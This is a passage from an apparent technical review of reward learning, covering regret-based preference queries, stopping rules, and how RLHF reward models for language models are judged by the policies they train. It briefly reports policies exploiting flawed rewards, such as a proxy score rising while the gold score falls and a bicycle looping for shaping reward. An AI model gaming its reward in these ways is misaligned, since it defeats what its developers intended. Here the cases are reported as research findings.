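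The value of a query also equals the expected rise in the return of the robot's best decision, because the answer does not change the average best achievable return. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses this form and defines the expected value of information as the expected change in the value of the current state after a query. The learner has to average over the candidates before it picks the best decision, because if it picked the best decision for each candidate and then averaged, every query would appear to be worth nothing.

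Mistaken answers lower the value of a query. If the nurse's answers follow the logistic formula from the previous section, a nurse with a weight of 2 mistakenly answers A 27% of the time, and one with a weight of 3.5 mistakenly answers C 38% of the time. The value of asking "A or C?" then drops from 0.33 to 0.18.

A query can ask about the reward directly instead of asking people to compare whole routes. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which ask whether the reward for an action in some state is at least b, and they use the minimax-regret solution to choose which reward to ask about. So that people don't have to judge a numerical reward, they suggest rephrasing the question as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Asking "Is avoiding a disturbance worth more than three minutes?" would settle the choice between A and C just as well as showing the routes.

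### Regret queries against entropy queries

The main competitor is a question chosen to reveal as much as possible about the reward. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, choose the question with the largest difference

(the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own uncertainty when answering),

where both terms are entropies. They subtract the person's uncertainty because an earlier method looked only for unpredictable answers. That method could give its highest score to a question that offers the same behaviour twice. It could also ask a passenger whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, a difference that nobody would notice.

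Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, tested entropy queries against queries chosen by regret. They define the regret of a path as a ratio, its cost under some weights divided by the lowest possible cost under those weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, which avoids the problem of choosing a unit. Each round has four steps:

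1. Take a sample of candidate weights and find the best path for each.
2. For every pair of candidates, add the regret of each one's best path under the other's weights.
3. Multiply this sum by the current probabilities of both candidates.
4. Show the person the two paths with the highest score, and update the probabilities using the answer.

For the three hospital candidates, the sum is 2.71 for the weights 2 and 9, 2.16 for 2 and 3.5, and 2 for 3.5 and 9. The last sum is the lowest possible because both weights lead to route A. The question chosen would therefore be "A or C?". Choosing it this way doesn't require working out what the robot would do after each answer, so the method is a shortcut to the value defined above.

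Wilde and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In the first, a car drove on a three-lane road, and four features, such as speed and distance to another car, described its driving. The second added features such as acceleration and sideways movement. In the third, a mobile robot crossed a space with 18 areas that a user might want it to use or avoid, which gave 19 unknown weights. The users were also simulated, with randomly drawn weights and logistic errors. Each experiment had 10 questions and 200 repetitions.

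The experiments used two error measures. Weight error depends only on the angle between the learned and true weights. Path error is the extra cost of the learned path under the true weights, as a fraction of the lowest cost. In the basic driving task, entropy queries led to a smaller weight error, but the path errors were similar. Regret queries had the lower path error from the second to the eighth question, and entropy queries had a slightly lower one for the last two.

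Regret queries had a clearer advantage in tasks with more features. In extended driving, the median path error after 10 entropy queries was about 0.05, and errors in the worst quarter of runs reached 0.2 or more. With regret queries, three-quarters of runs had errors very close to zero after eight questions. The mobile robot found the best path in nearly all runs after five regret queries. With entropy queries, its median error reached zero after eight, but the mean was still about 0.15. Both methods estimated the user's weights equally poorly in this task, so the robot could find the best path without learning what the user valued.

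Wilde and colleagues then tested which error better predicts performance in new situations. For the driving task, they drew 40 sets of true weights, generated 200 estimates of each, and moved the other car to five new starting positions. The table gives the correlation between each training error and the path error in the new situations, along with the average probability that the simulated user answered correctly in the main experiment.

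| Task | Correct answers, entropy | Correct answers, regret | Correlation of path error with test error | Correlation of weight error with test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Extended driving | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot | 0.99 | 0.99 | none | none |

Regret queries were easier to answer in both driving tasks because they show paths with very different costs. The high correlations for path error are good evidence that small differences in weights can matter less than their effect on the path. But the new driving situations differed only in where the other car started. In the mobile-robot task, where the start and goal locations varied, neither path error nor weight error predicted anything. That task's features describe particular places, so a path that avoids an area provides no information about how much the user would mind crossing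 it on another journey.

The study has no human participants, and nobody could compute path error for a real person, because that requires knowing the true weights. Comparing the queries by path error also favours regret queries, which are designed to reduce it. Researchers who want to know the reward itself have a reason to prefer entropy queries. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), whose software library *APReL* offers both kinds, accordingly treat regret queries as a tool for finding the best behaviour rather than the reward function.

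### When to stop asking

A learner can stop asking once no plausible answer would change the decision. Liu turns this into a margin rule for problems with linear costs. Let r be the radius of a region around the predicted costs that contains the true average costs with high probability. The distance to degeneracy is the smallest change in the prediction that would lead to a different decision. If ĉ is the prediction, w_j the best decision and w_k any other corner of the feasible region, this distance is

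min over k of ĉ · (w_k − w_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖.

If r is smaller than this distance, the whole region lies inside one cone, so the decision is settled.

With the weight on a minute fixed at 1, the choice between routes A and C changes at a disturbance weight of 3. An estimate of 9 that could be off by 5 in either direction is enough to choose A, because the whole range is above 3. An estimate of 3.2 that could be off by 0.5 is ten times as precise but leaves the choice open, because its range includes 3. A learner that always asked about the least certain quantity would keep refining the first estimate, even though this would not change the route.

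How many observations the rule saves depends on how often situations fall near a boundary. Liu describes this with a soft-margin condition, which requires the fraction of situations within a distance t of a boundary to be at most K · t^κ for small t. When κ is larger, fewer situations fall near a boundary, so a learner can settle most decisions with few observations and use the rest for those near a boundary.

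The margin rule can also require too many questions to decide between two nearly equal routes. If the weight is between 2.7 and 3.7, route A is at most 0.3 worse than C, which happens when the true weight is 2.7. Operators who would accept that loss can use maximum regret as the test and stop asking questions at once.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its information gain, and stop when even the best question's score is negative. They prove that stopping then is optimal for this combined score, because no later question adds more information, on average, than the best one available now.

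The same proof does not work for regret. Suppose the disturbance weight is 4 with a probability of 90% and 2 with a probability of 10%, and that each answer is correct 85% of the time, independently of the others. The robot takes A, with an expected regret of 0.1. If a nurse answers C once, the probability of a weight of 2 rises to 39%, which is too low to make the robot switch, so a single question has no value. If the nurse answers C twice, the probability rises to 78% and the robot switches. Asking twice therefore lowers the expected regret from 0.1 to about 0.05, but a learner that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question. Measuring a question's value in regret does have a practical advantage over measuring it in bits, because operators can directly compare the minutes saved on future runs with the minutes of a nurse's time.

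### Asking about directions

Computing regret for many candidates means solving many planning problems. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, avoid this by using the fact that the scale of a prediction doesn't affect the decision. They divide each predicted cost vector by its length, so that only its direction remains. The directional uncertainty of a situation x is the largest distance between any two models' normalised predictions,

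max over models h₁, h₂ of ‖h₁(x)/‖h₁(x)‖ − h₂(x)/‖h₂(x)‖‖.

The learner starts with finite lists of models and situations. It picks a situation at random, with probability proportional to the situation's directional uncertainty, and observes the costs there. It then computes each model's average SPO loss on the data so far, giving more weight to situations it was unlikely to pick so that the average is unbiased. Finally, it discards every model whose loss exceeds the lowest loss by more than a tolerance that shrinks over time.

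Direction is only a rough guide to decisions. The hospital weights (1, 4) and (1, 9) are 0.13 apart after normalisation and lead to the same route. The weights (1, 2.9) and (1, 3.1) are only 0.02 apart and lead to different routes. Wan and colleagues therefore assume that every prediction keeps a minimum angle from the nearest boundary. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected decision loss after T observations exceeds that of the best model on the list by at most

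4γL · √(log(2T|H|/δ) / T),

where |H| is the number of models, γ adds up the initial directional uncertainties, and L depends on the size of the problem and the minimum angle. This rate is no faster than that of ordinary supervised learning, apart from constants.

The decision-based method has a proven advantage under a further assumption, that every suboptimal model is worse than the best by at least a fixed amount. It then eliminates all suboptimal models within a fixed number of observations, with high probability. A method that uses ordinary distances and squared error can fail to do so however long it runs. In the counterexample, two models have errors that lie symmetrically on either side of the true average, so squared error cannot separate them, although they lead to different decisions. The two methods differ in both how they choose situations and how they discard models, so the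 comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

The experiments separate the effects of the two changes. One experiment used more than 60,000 patient records to decide who has cardiovascular disease, with a missed case weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm. The learner chose among 15 groups of patients and had to pick the best of five linear models. Over 100 trials, discarding models by decision loss reduced the test loss substantially, and choosing situations by direction added a moderate improvement. The advantage over methods that ignore decisions grew as missed cases were weighted more heavily. But four of the five models were trained on 10 to 100 records and the fifth on 10,000, so the learner faced an easier choice than it would in most applications.

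The other experiment assigned five writing tasks, such as summarising and translating, to four language models, the strongest of which could take only one task. People rated the models' output for 50 short texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The full method again had the lowest decision loss. The methods based on squared error predicted the ratings well but did not end up with the predictor that gave the best assignment.

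All of this requires observed costs. In the language-model experiment, the costs are ratings with the sign reversed, so the result depends on treating a person's rating as a measurement. If people only state preferences, the learner can still choose situations by directional uncertainty, because that calculation uses only the models' predictions. But it can't discard models by SPO loss, which requires the observed cost c. It would have to use a prediction loss instead, discarding the models that explain the answers badly, and the guarantees above would not apply.

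Preferences have one advantage over observed costs. An error-free choice between two routes depends only on the direction of the person's weights, and it shows which side of a boundary those weights lie on. Asking "A or C?" directly tests whether the disturbance weight exceeds 3, whereas a learner that observes costs must estimate the weight to find out. Liu recommends applying this principle to language models by collecting preference labels for prompts on which plausible models disagree about the action, not merely about the size of a score.

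### Demonstrations first

A learner needs an initial belief about the reward before it can compute the value of a question. Bıyık and colleagues get this belief from demonstrations, using the exponential model from maximum entropy IRL, and then refine it with preference queries. They argue that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse. Demonstrations are equally informative at any time because the learner doesn't choose them, but it can choose more informative questions after seeing them. This follows immediately for a single question but is less certain for a series, because the learner picks questions one at a time, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed to find the best series.

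In their simulations, learning was consistently but only slightly better with the demonstration first, over 100 runs in each of four environments. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. One demonstration and 10 questions brought the learned weights as close to the true ones as 30 questions alone did in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task.

With the robot arm, which is hard to control, learning was slower after three demonstrations than after one, because poor demonstrations had concentrated the belief around the wrong reward. In a study with a real arm, 15 people trained it with either five demonstrations and Bayesian IRL or one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged the robot trained with questions significantly better at the task. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and the robots trained only on demonstrations sometimes gave so much weight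 to avoiding an obstacle that they never reached for the goal. Participants did not find answering questions significantly easier, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

These comparisons measured information about the weights or people's overall impressions, not regret. The same reasoning about order applies to regret if the learner picks the single most valuable question, because it can always ignore the demonstration and ask the question it would have asked without it.

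### When the candidates or the answer model are wrong

Regret calculated from candidate rewards is only as accurate as the candidates and the model of how people answer. For example, a robot that mistakes the nurse's habit of taking route C for a preference might be left with only the weights 2 and 2.5 as candidates. Route C is best under both, so no answer could change the robot's choice of route, and it stops asking. Regan and Boutilier's guarantee does not apply, because the candidates do not include the true reward. This failure is more likely when questions are chosen by regret than by information, because a robot choosing by information would keep asking questions to distinguish 2 from 2.5 and might get answers that neither weight explains well.

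The assumed model of how the nurse answers can also change the decision. Suppose the weights 2, 3.5 and 9 are again equally likely, and the nurse answers C once. Under the logistic model, someone with a weight of 9 would almost never give that answer, so the robot switches to C. If everyone instead errs 15% of the time, whatever the stakes, a weight of 9 remains plausible. The expected regret is then 0.74 for A and 0.85 for C, so the robot stays with A.

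Some evidence suggests that a wrong model of how people answer need not do much harm. The learner of Wilde and colleagues assumed a constant error rate of 15%, while the simulated users followed the logistic formula, and it still found good paths quickly. Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "About Equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulations, and they extended their method to learn how large a difference must be for each person to notice it. Both results concern random errors, which further answers can correct, so they give no assurance about a person who misunderstands the question in the same way every time.

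If operators doubt the candidates, they can keep a wider set. With every disturbance weight from 0 to 10 still possible, the habit would no longer stop the robot from asking "A or C?". The robot would have to ask more questions, and its decisions would be more cautious in the meantime. A wider range of weights doesn't help if a feature is missing, such as a slippery floor that the nurse avoids. The resulting reward may then fail in other buildings.

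*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) widens the belief only where the demonstrations were unreliable. Its method keeps the learned belief about features that the person taught well, makes the belief about neglected features completely flat, and sets the weights of features irrelevant to the task close to zero. The next questions then automatically concern the neglected features. In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects through a cluttered space, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. The method detects neglect from the variation in the demonstrations, so it might miss a consistent habit like the nurse's.

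Merker and colleagues also tell people which features the robot is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. In a user study, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. But the researchers then model people's answers as if people ignored every other feature. A nurse who looked only at disturbances, as asked, would prefer A to C however little a disturbance mattered, so even an error-free answer would not reveal how many minutes a disturbance is worth.

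## How can reward models for language models be judged by the policies they train?

Chatbots are the largest practical use of learned rewards. Developers train them with RLHF, which *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) calls central to systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. In MDP terms, the user's prompt is the state, a complete reply is a single action and the language model is the policy.

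The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example replies, which gives a starting policy π₀.
2. They sample pairs of replies from π₀, and people pick the better reply in each pair.
3. They fit a reward model R̂ to these choices, using the logistic formula for the difference between two scores.
4. They adjust the language model to maximise the average of R̂ minus λ · KL(π‖π₀).

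The KL divergence in the last step measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of π₀. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to π₀.

In this two-stage learning, developers usually test R̂ by its accuracy, the share of reply pairs that it ranks as people did. The share it gets wrong is a prediction loss, which counts a mistake between two nearly equal replies as much as one between a good reply and a dangerous one. The test pairs may also look nothing like what the trained policy writes.

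A decision loss would instead be

L(R̂) = (highest possible average true reward) − (average true reward of T(R̂, π₀)),

where T(R̂, π₀) is the policy that training with R̂ produces from π₀. As before, comparing two models requires only the second term.

A reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trains. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap". *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and found that accuracy only weakly predicted the quality of the resulting policies. On one benchmark, a score that also took the written reasons into account had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality.

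### Correct rankings, slow training

Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and returns the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model leads to the best decision here because it ranks the best reply first. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this need not be true of RLHF, because gradient training changes the policy in small steps whose size depends on the gaps between scores.

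Suppose a policy takes each of the three hospital routes a third of the time. One reward model scores A at 0.01, C at 0 and B at −0.01, which is the correct order. Another scores A at 1, B at 0 and C at −1, which reverses B and C. Each gradient step favours a route in proportion to its probability and to how far its score is above the average. At the start of training, the average true cost therefore falls about 17 times as fast with the second model.

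Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to replies sampled from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to this variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

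They then construct two extreme reward models. The first ranks every reply correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the replies the policy is likely to produce, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks almost every pair of replies incorrectly but gives one good reply a much higher score than the rest, and training quickly makes that reply common. These proofs assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for every reply, which no real language model has.

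Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the hospital example but wouldn't work in general, because real training estimates the gradient from a sample of replies, and larger scores also amplify the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose two replies are equally good, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that produces the first reply fairly often will learn quickly from the first model. If it almost never produces the second reply, the second model will give nearly all of its replies the same score, and training will stall. A different starting policy can reverse which reward model works better, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model.

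The earlier sections treated two rewards as equivalent if they led to the same optimal decision. With a limited training budget, two such rewards can still produce different policies, so the decision loss has to include the training procedure, just as it included the planner in the earlier examples.

### A simulated truth

Testing these claims requires a true reward, which nobody has for chatbot replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the usual workaround in 2023, which is to treat the scores of a strong existing reward model, the "gold" model, as the true reward. The gold model labels comparisons, a smaller "proxy" model learns from those labels, and the gold model scores the policy trained against the proxy. In their experiments, the proxy's score kept rising during training while the gold score peaked and then fell.

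Razin and colleagues used a gold model called ArmoRM to label training data for five reward models, which differed in how many of their training pairs came from the starting policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth model by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing the order. The table also includes the gold model. All scores are on a common scale.

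| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the data set's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

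The reward model that ordered replies correctly but left small gaps between their scores raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with a proxy beat training directly with the gold model. After one pass, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the data set's replies. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

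The negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it comes from only a few reward models, one of which was deliberately built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because with an inaccurate proxy the gold score levels off sooner and may then fall.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The reward model that produced the highest gold score varied with the policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score didn't rise as much.

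### Comparisons that follow the policy

A reward model learns from replies that π₀ wrote, but it has to score replies from a policy that keeps changing. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy π would be more likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

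w = [π(winner) · π(loser)] / [π₀(winner) · π₀(loser)].

People's choice probabilities cancel, as the transition probabilities did in off-policy evaluation. The reward model is then trained to minimise the weighted prediction loss. With unlimited data, it becomes the best available approximation to people's choices on the current policy's replies rather than the starting policy's. This matters if the reward model is too simple to predict choices accurately on all replies, which is also when decision losses helped in the road examples.

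In practice, Ackermann and colleagues train the policy on 100,000 samples, refit the reward model with new weights, and continue training in this way for two or three rounds. After each refit, the KL penalty measures distance from the previous round's policy instead of π₀. On a summarisation task, a gold model compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the policy's win rate rose from 62.9% for standard RLHF to 73.6% after three rounds, averaged over three runs. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. The gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four percentage points.

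It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the reweighting. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raise each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times more likely gets a weight of only about 1.01. In a single-run comparison, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time, the new KL penalty without a new reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new penalty, which lets the policy move further.

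Bilevel methods let the comparisons follow the policy in a more direct way. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, write RLHF as two nested problems:

- The lower problem finds the policy π*(R̂) that is optimal for the reward model R̂.
- The upper problem chooses R̂ to make people's answers about pairs of outputs from π*(R̂) as likely as possible.

Changing R̂ now changes the predicted answers, and it also changes the policy and therefore the pairs that people compare. Ordinary RLHF ignores this second effect. Including it requires the derivative of the optimal policy with respect to the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues obtain this derivative from the same implicit formula, with the same inverse Hessian, that decision-focused learning uses for environment models. In simulated robot-control tasks, their method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

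Inverting a Hessian is impossible for a language model with billions of parameters. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid it because, with a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy reveals the reward:

R̂(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x.

Comparing two replies to the same prompt cancels that term, so the upper-level problem can be written in terms of the policy alone. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) instead keeps an explicit reward model in its bilevel problem and uses demonstrations as well as preferences.

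In a bilevel method, people's answers about the current policy's outputs serve as the ground truth. But the upper-level loss, like other preference losses, measures how well the reward model predicts those answers, and in this setting it can favour a worse policy.

For example, suppose π₀ takes routes A and B equally often, β is 1, and a nurse's answers follow the logistic formula with the true reward gap of 6. Under the true reward, the trained robot takes A 99.8% of the time. Almost every comparison is then between A and A, so the answer is random and the average loss is 0.69. A reward model with a gap of only 1.3 leads the robot to take B in 21% of runs. Its loss is lower, at 0.54, because many of its comparisons are between A and B, and those answers are easy to predict. But its average regret is about 1.3, compared with 0.015 under the true reward.

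Ding and colleagues note that their extra gradient term pushes the policy towards replies that differ as much as possible, which they regard as useful exploration. They also report that training can become unstable if this term, or the share of newly generated pairs, is too large.

The upper problem is a real decision objective if the true reward is known. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) includes such a case, where the lower problem trains an agent on an auxiliary reward and the upper problem scores the agent on the original task.

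Collecting new human answers throughout training is expensive, so in their experiments with language models, Ding and colleagues instead labelled new pairs with the policy's own implied reward or with an existing reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and had a language model compare its replies with the preferred replies in the data set. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model, won 39.1% of the time. Adding new replies raised the win rate to 50.4% with the policy's own labels and 47.2% with the reward model's, while relabelling old replies without generating new ones lowered it to 36.4%.

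Human labels are not a fully reliable standard either, because annotators disagree, their standards drift, and they may favour long replies. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) distinguishes annotators from an ideal judge whom nobody observes. If each of the annotators' choice probabilities could differ from the ideal judge's by up to ρ, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary bilevel loss plus ρβ times the average size of the policy's log-ratio gaps. The added term penalises the policy for strongly preferring some of its own replies over others. This limits the damage from a bias towards length but can't identify length as the source of the error.

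### Guarding against scores that are too high

A reward model can also allow for its own errors without new comparisons. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model to minimise

V(π_R̂; R̂) − V(π_ref; R̂) + β · (prediction loss on the comparisons),

where V(π; R̂) is the average score of policy π under R̂. The policy π_R̂ is best-of-n sampling with R̂, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and β here sets the weight of the prediction loss.

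The first term is the self-assessed return. Maximising it made rewards grow without limit in the hospital example, so Xu and colleagues minimise it. If a reply gets a high score but resembles nothing in the comparisons, lowering its score reduces the first term and leaves the prediction loss unchanged, so training lowers the score until best-of-n sampling no longer picks the reply. If people's choices support a high score, lowering it raises the prediction loss. The prediction loss also rules out giving every reply the same score, because the model would then predict each choice at 50%.

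Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover. The gap shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true reward.

The method was tested on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model. A separate language model compared the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

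| Reward model | Trained with a KL penalty | Trained without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a nearly useless policy, but the pessimistic one did not. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning removes the worst overestimates, but weak evidence that it leads to a better final policy, because the pessimistic model's 40.8% is hardly higher than the 40.2% the ordinary model reached with a penalty.

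The gain was clearer when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A model's estimate of positive sentiment served as the true reward, both for labelling the comparisons and for scoring the results. The pessimistic method scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for standard RLHF. The pessimistic method's regret was therefore at most 1.7 percentage points, since no policy can score above 100%.

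Pessimism about rewards can make a policy too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) minimise the largest regret over a set of plausible rewards, as in the minimax-regret policies of the previous section. Their set contains every reward whose scores for a prompt's replies differ from the learned scores by at most δ in total.

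For a single prompt, let r̂ᵢ be the learned score of reply i and πᵢ its probability. The largest regret is then

δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σᵢ πᵢ r̂ᵢ.

The worst plausible reward adds the full δ to the score of one reply that already scores well but that the policy rarely gives. The best policy therefore shifts some probability towards other high-scoring replies, but not towards low-scoring ones.

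Suppose three replies have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. A policy that always gives the first reply has a largest regret of 1, because the second reply's true score might be 4. Giving the first reply 75% of the time and the second 25% reduces the largest regret to 0.75. A policy that maximised its worst-case reward would split evenly between the first two replies. If the learned scores are right, the regret-based 75/25 split gets an average reward of 2.75, and the even split gets 2.5. Wang and colleagues prove that this ordering holds whenever the learned scores rank the replies correctly.

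Nobody can list every possible reply, so the training algorithm works with small groups of sampled replies. Each reply's score gets a bonus that estimates how likely that reply is to be the worst case. The final version spreads the bonus over several replies and increases δ as the policy moves away from π₀.

In tests with a half-billion-parameter chatbot, a separate gold model and the proxy ranked 85.7% of pairs the same way. The table gives each method's highest gold score during training, measured as an improvement over the starting policy and averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms for language models.

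| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Regret over plausible rewards, final version | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the bonus on one reply | 1.17 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The regret objective clearly did better than the worst-case one, but its simpler version did worse than both standard algorithms, so its advantage over those algorithms depends on the refinements. The gold model also helped to choose δ and the other settings, and finding the peak requires tracking the gold score. Developers without a gold model would need human judgments to choose the settings and find the peak.

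### Fresh judgments from people

A gold model makes the decision loss measurable because it can score any reply, including replies that nobody has labelled. Researchers can then detect a policy whose proxy score rises while its gold score falls. But such a test shows that a method works for people only if people judge as the gold model does. A gold model applies one fixed standard, whereas annotators disagree with one another. It was also trained on a limited set of comparisons, so it may share some of the proxy's errors. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular simulator, but both judges were models rather than people.

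Researchers now often compare reward models by training a policy with each, but they usually have AI judges evaluate the policies. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports an average advantage of 12.92% over a baseline, as judged by four language models. *RightDiff* (2026) reports the highest win rates among the reward models it tested on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks that use AI judges. It also checks whether the advantage remains after correcting for length, since a policy can win such comparisons by writing longer responses.

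Checks against human ratings are rarer and smaller. *CogEvol* (2026) trains language models to generate learning environments and uses one reward for both training and evaluation. It also collected human ratings of 128 generated pages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. The gap varied across pages, whereas a uniform gap would have been harmless. The reward gives zero to a page that fails a basic check, while people may give it partial credit for the parts that work.

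*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to testing the decision. People compared replies from a trained policy with replies from the policy it started from, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the trained policy won 50.7% of the comparisons and lost 8.7%. When four AI judges voted, it won 63.3% and lost 13.3%. Both groups favored the trained policy, but people called many more ties, about 41% compared with 23%.

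The human sample was small and the annotators were not experts. A win rate measures how often a reply was better, not by how much, so it doesn't measure regret. The comparison was with the starting policy, so it shows that the reward improved the policy, but not that it did so more than another reward would have.

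## Does a reward that gives good decisions in one environment give them in another?

One reason to learn a reward instead of a policy is to reuse it in other environments. A policy specifies what a robot does in one building, whereas a planner can combine a reward with the map of any building. But training on decisions teaches a learner to distinguish rewards only when they lead to different decisions in the training environment, and the differences it misses may affect decisions in other environments.

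### A second building

Suppose the hospital robot has learned the weights (1, 3.1), while the true weights are still (1, 4). In the first building, the learned costs are 10 for route A, 13.3 for B and 10.1 for C. The robot takes A, which is correct.

The operators then use the same reward model in a new building with two routes. Route D takes 12 minutes and disturbs nobody, and route E takes 8.5 minutes and disturbs one patient. Their true costs are 12 and 12.5. The learned cost of E is only 11.6, so the robot takes E, with a regret of 0.5.

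The best route changes at a disturbance weight of 3 in the first building and 3.5 in the new building. A weight between the two gives perfect decisions in the first building and wrong ones in the new one, and further runs in the first building can't reveal the problem. A weight far above both values can also give wrong decisions, as in the wing from earlier sections, where the choice is between 10 minutes with no disturbance and 5 minutes with one.

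| Learned weights | First building | New building | Other wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3.1) | A, regret 0 | E, regret 0.5 | Shorter route, regret 0 |
| (1, 4) | A, regret 0 | D, regret 0 | Shorter route, regret 0 |
| (1, 9) | A, regret 0 | D, regret 0 | Longer route, regret 1 |

### Changes that are harmless everywhere

Some changes to a reward never affect the best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another, called potential-based shaping:

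R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and states that end the task get zero. Along any run that starts in s₀, the added rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, without changing their ranking. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same states and discount factor.

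Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy look best unless something more is known about the MDP. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) illustrate this with a bicycle that gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. Riding one step forward and one step back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal would also subtract 3 for each step away, and the round trip would again total −2.

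### Changes that are harmless in only one environment

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) lists further changes to the reward that preserve the best policy only under particular dynamics. The simplest is to change the reward for something that cannot happen. Another is to move reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same.

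For example, suppose a lift is equally likely to open on a quiet ward, with a true reward of 0, or a busy one, with a true reward of −10. The true reward averages −5, and so does a learned reward that swaps the two numbers, so every policy has the same expected return under both. But if the lift in another building always opens on the quiet ward, the true reward for taking it is 0 and the learned reward is −10.

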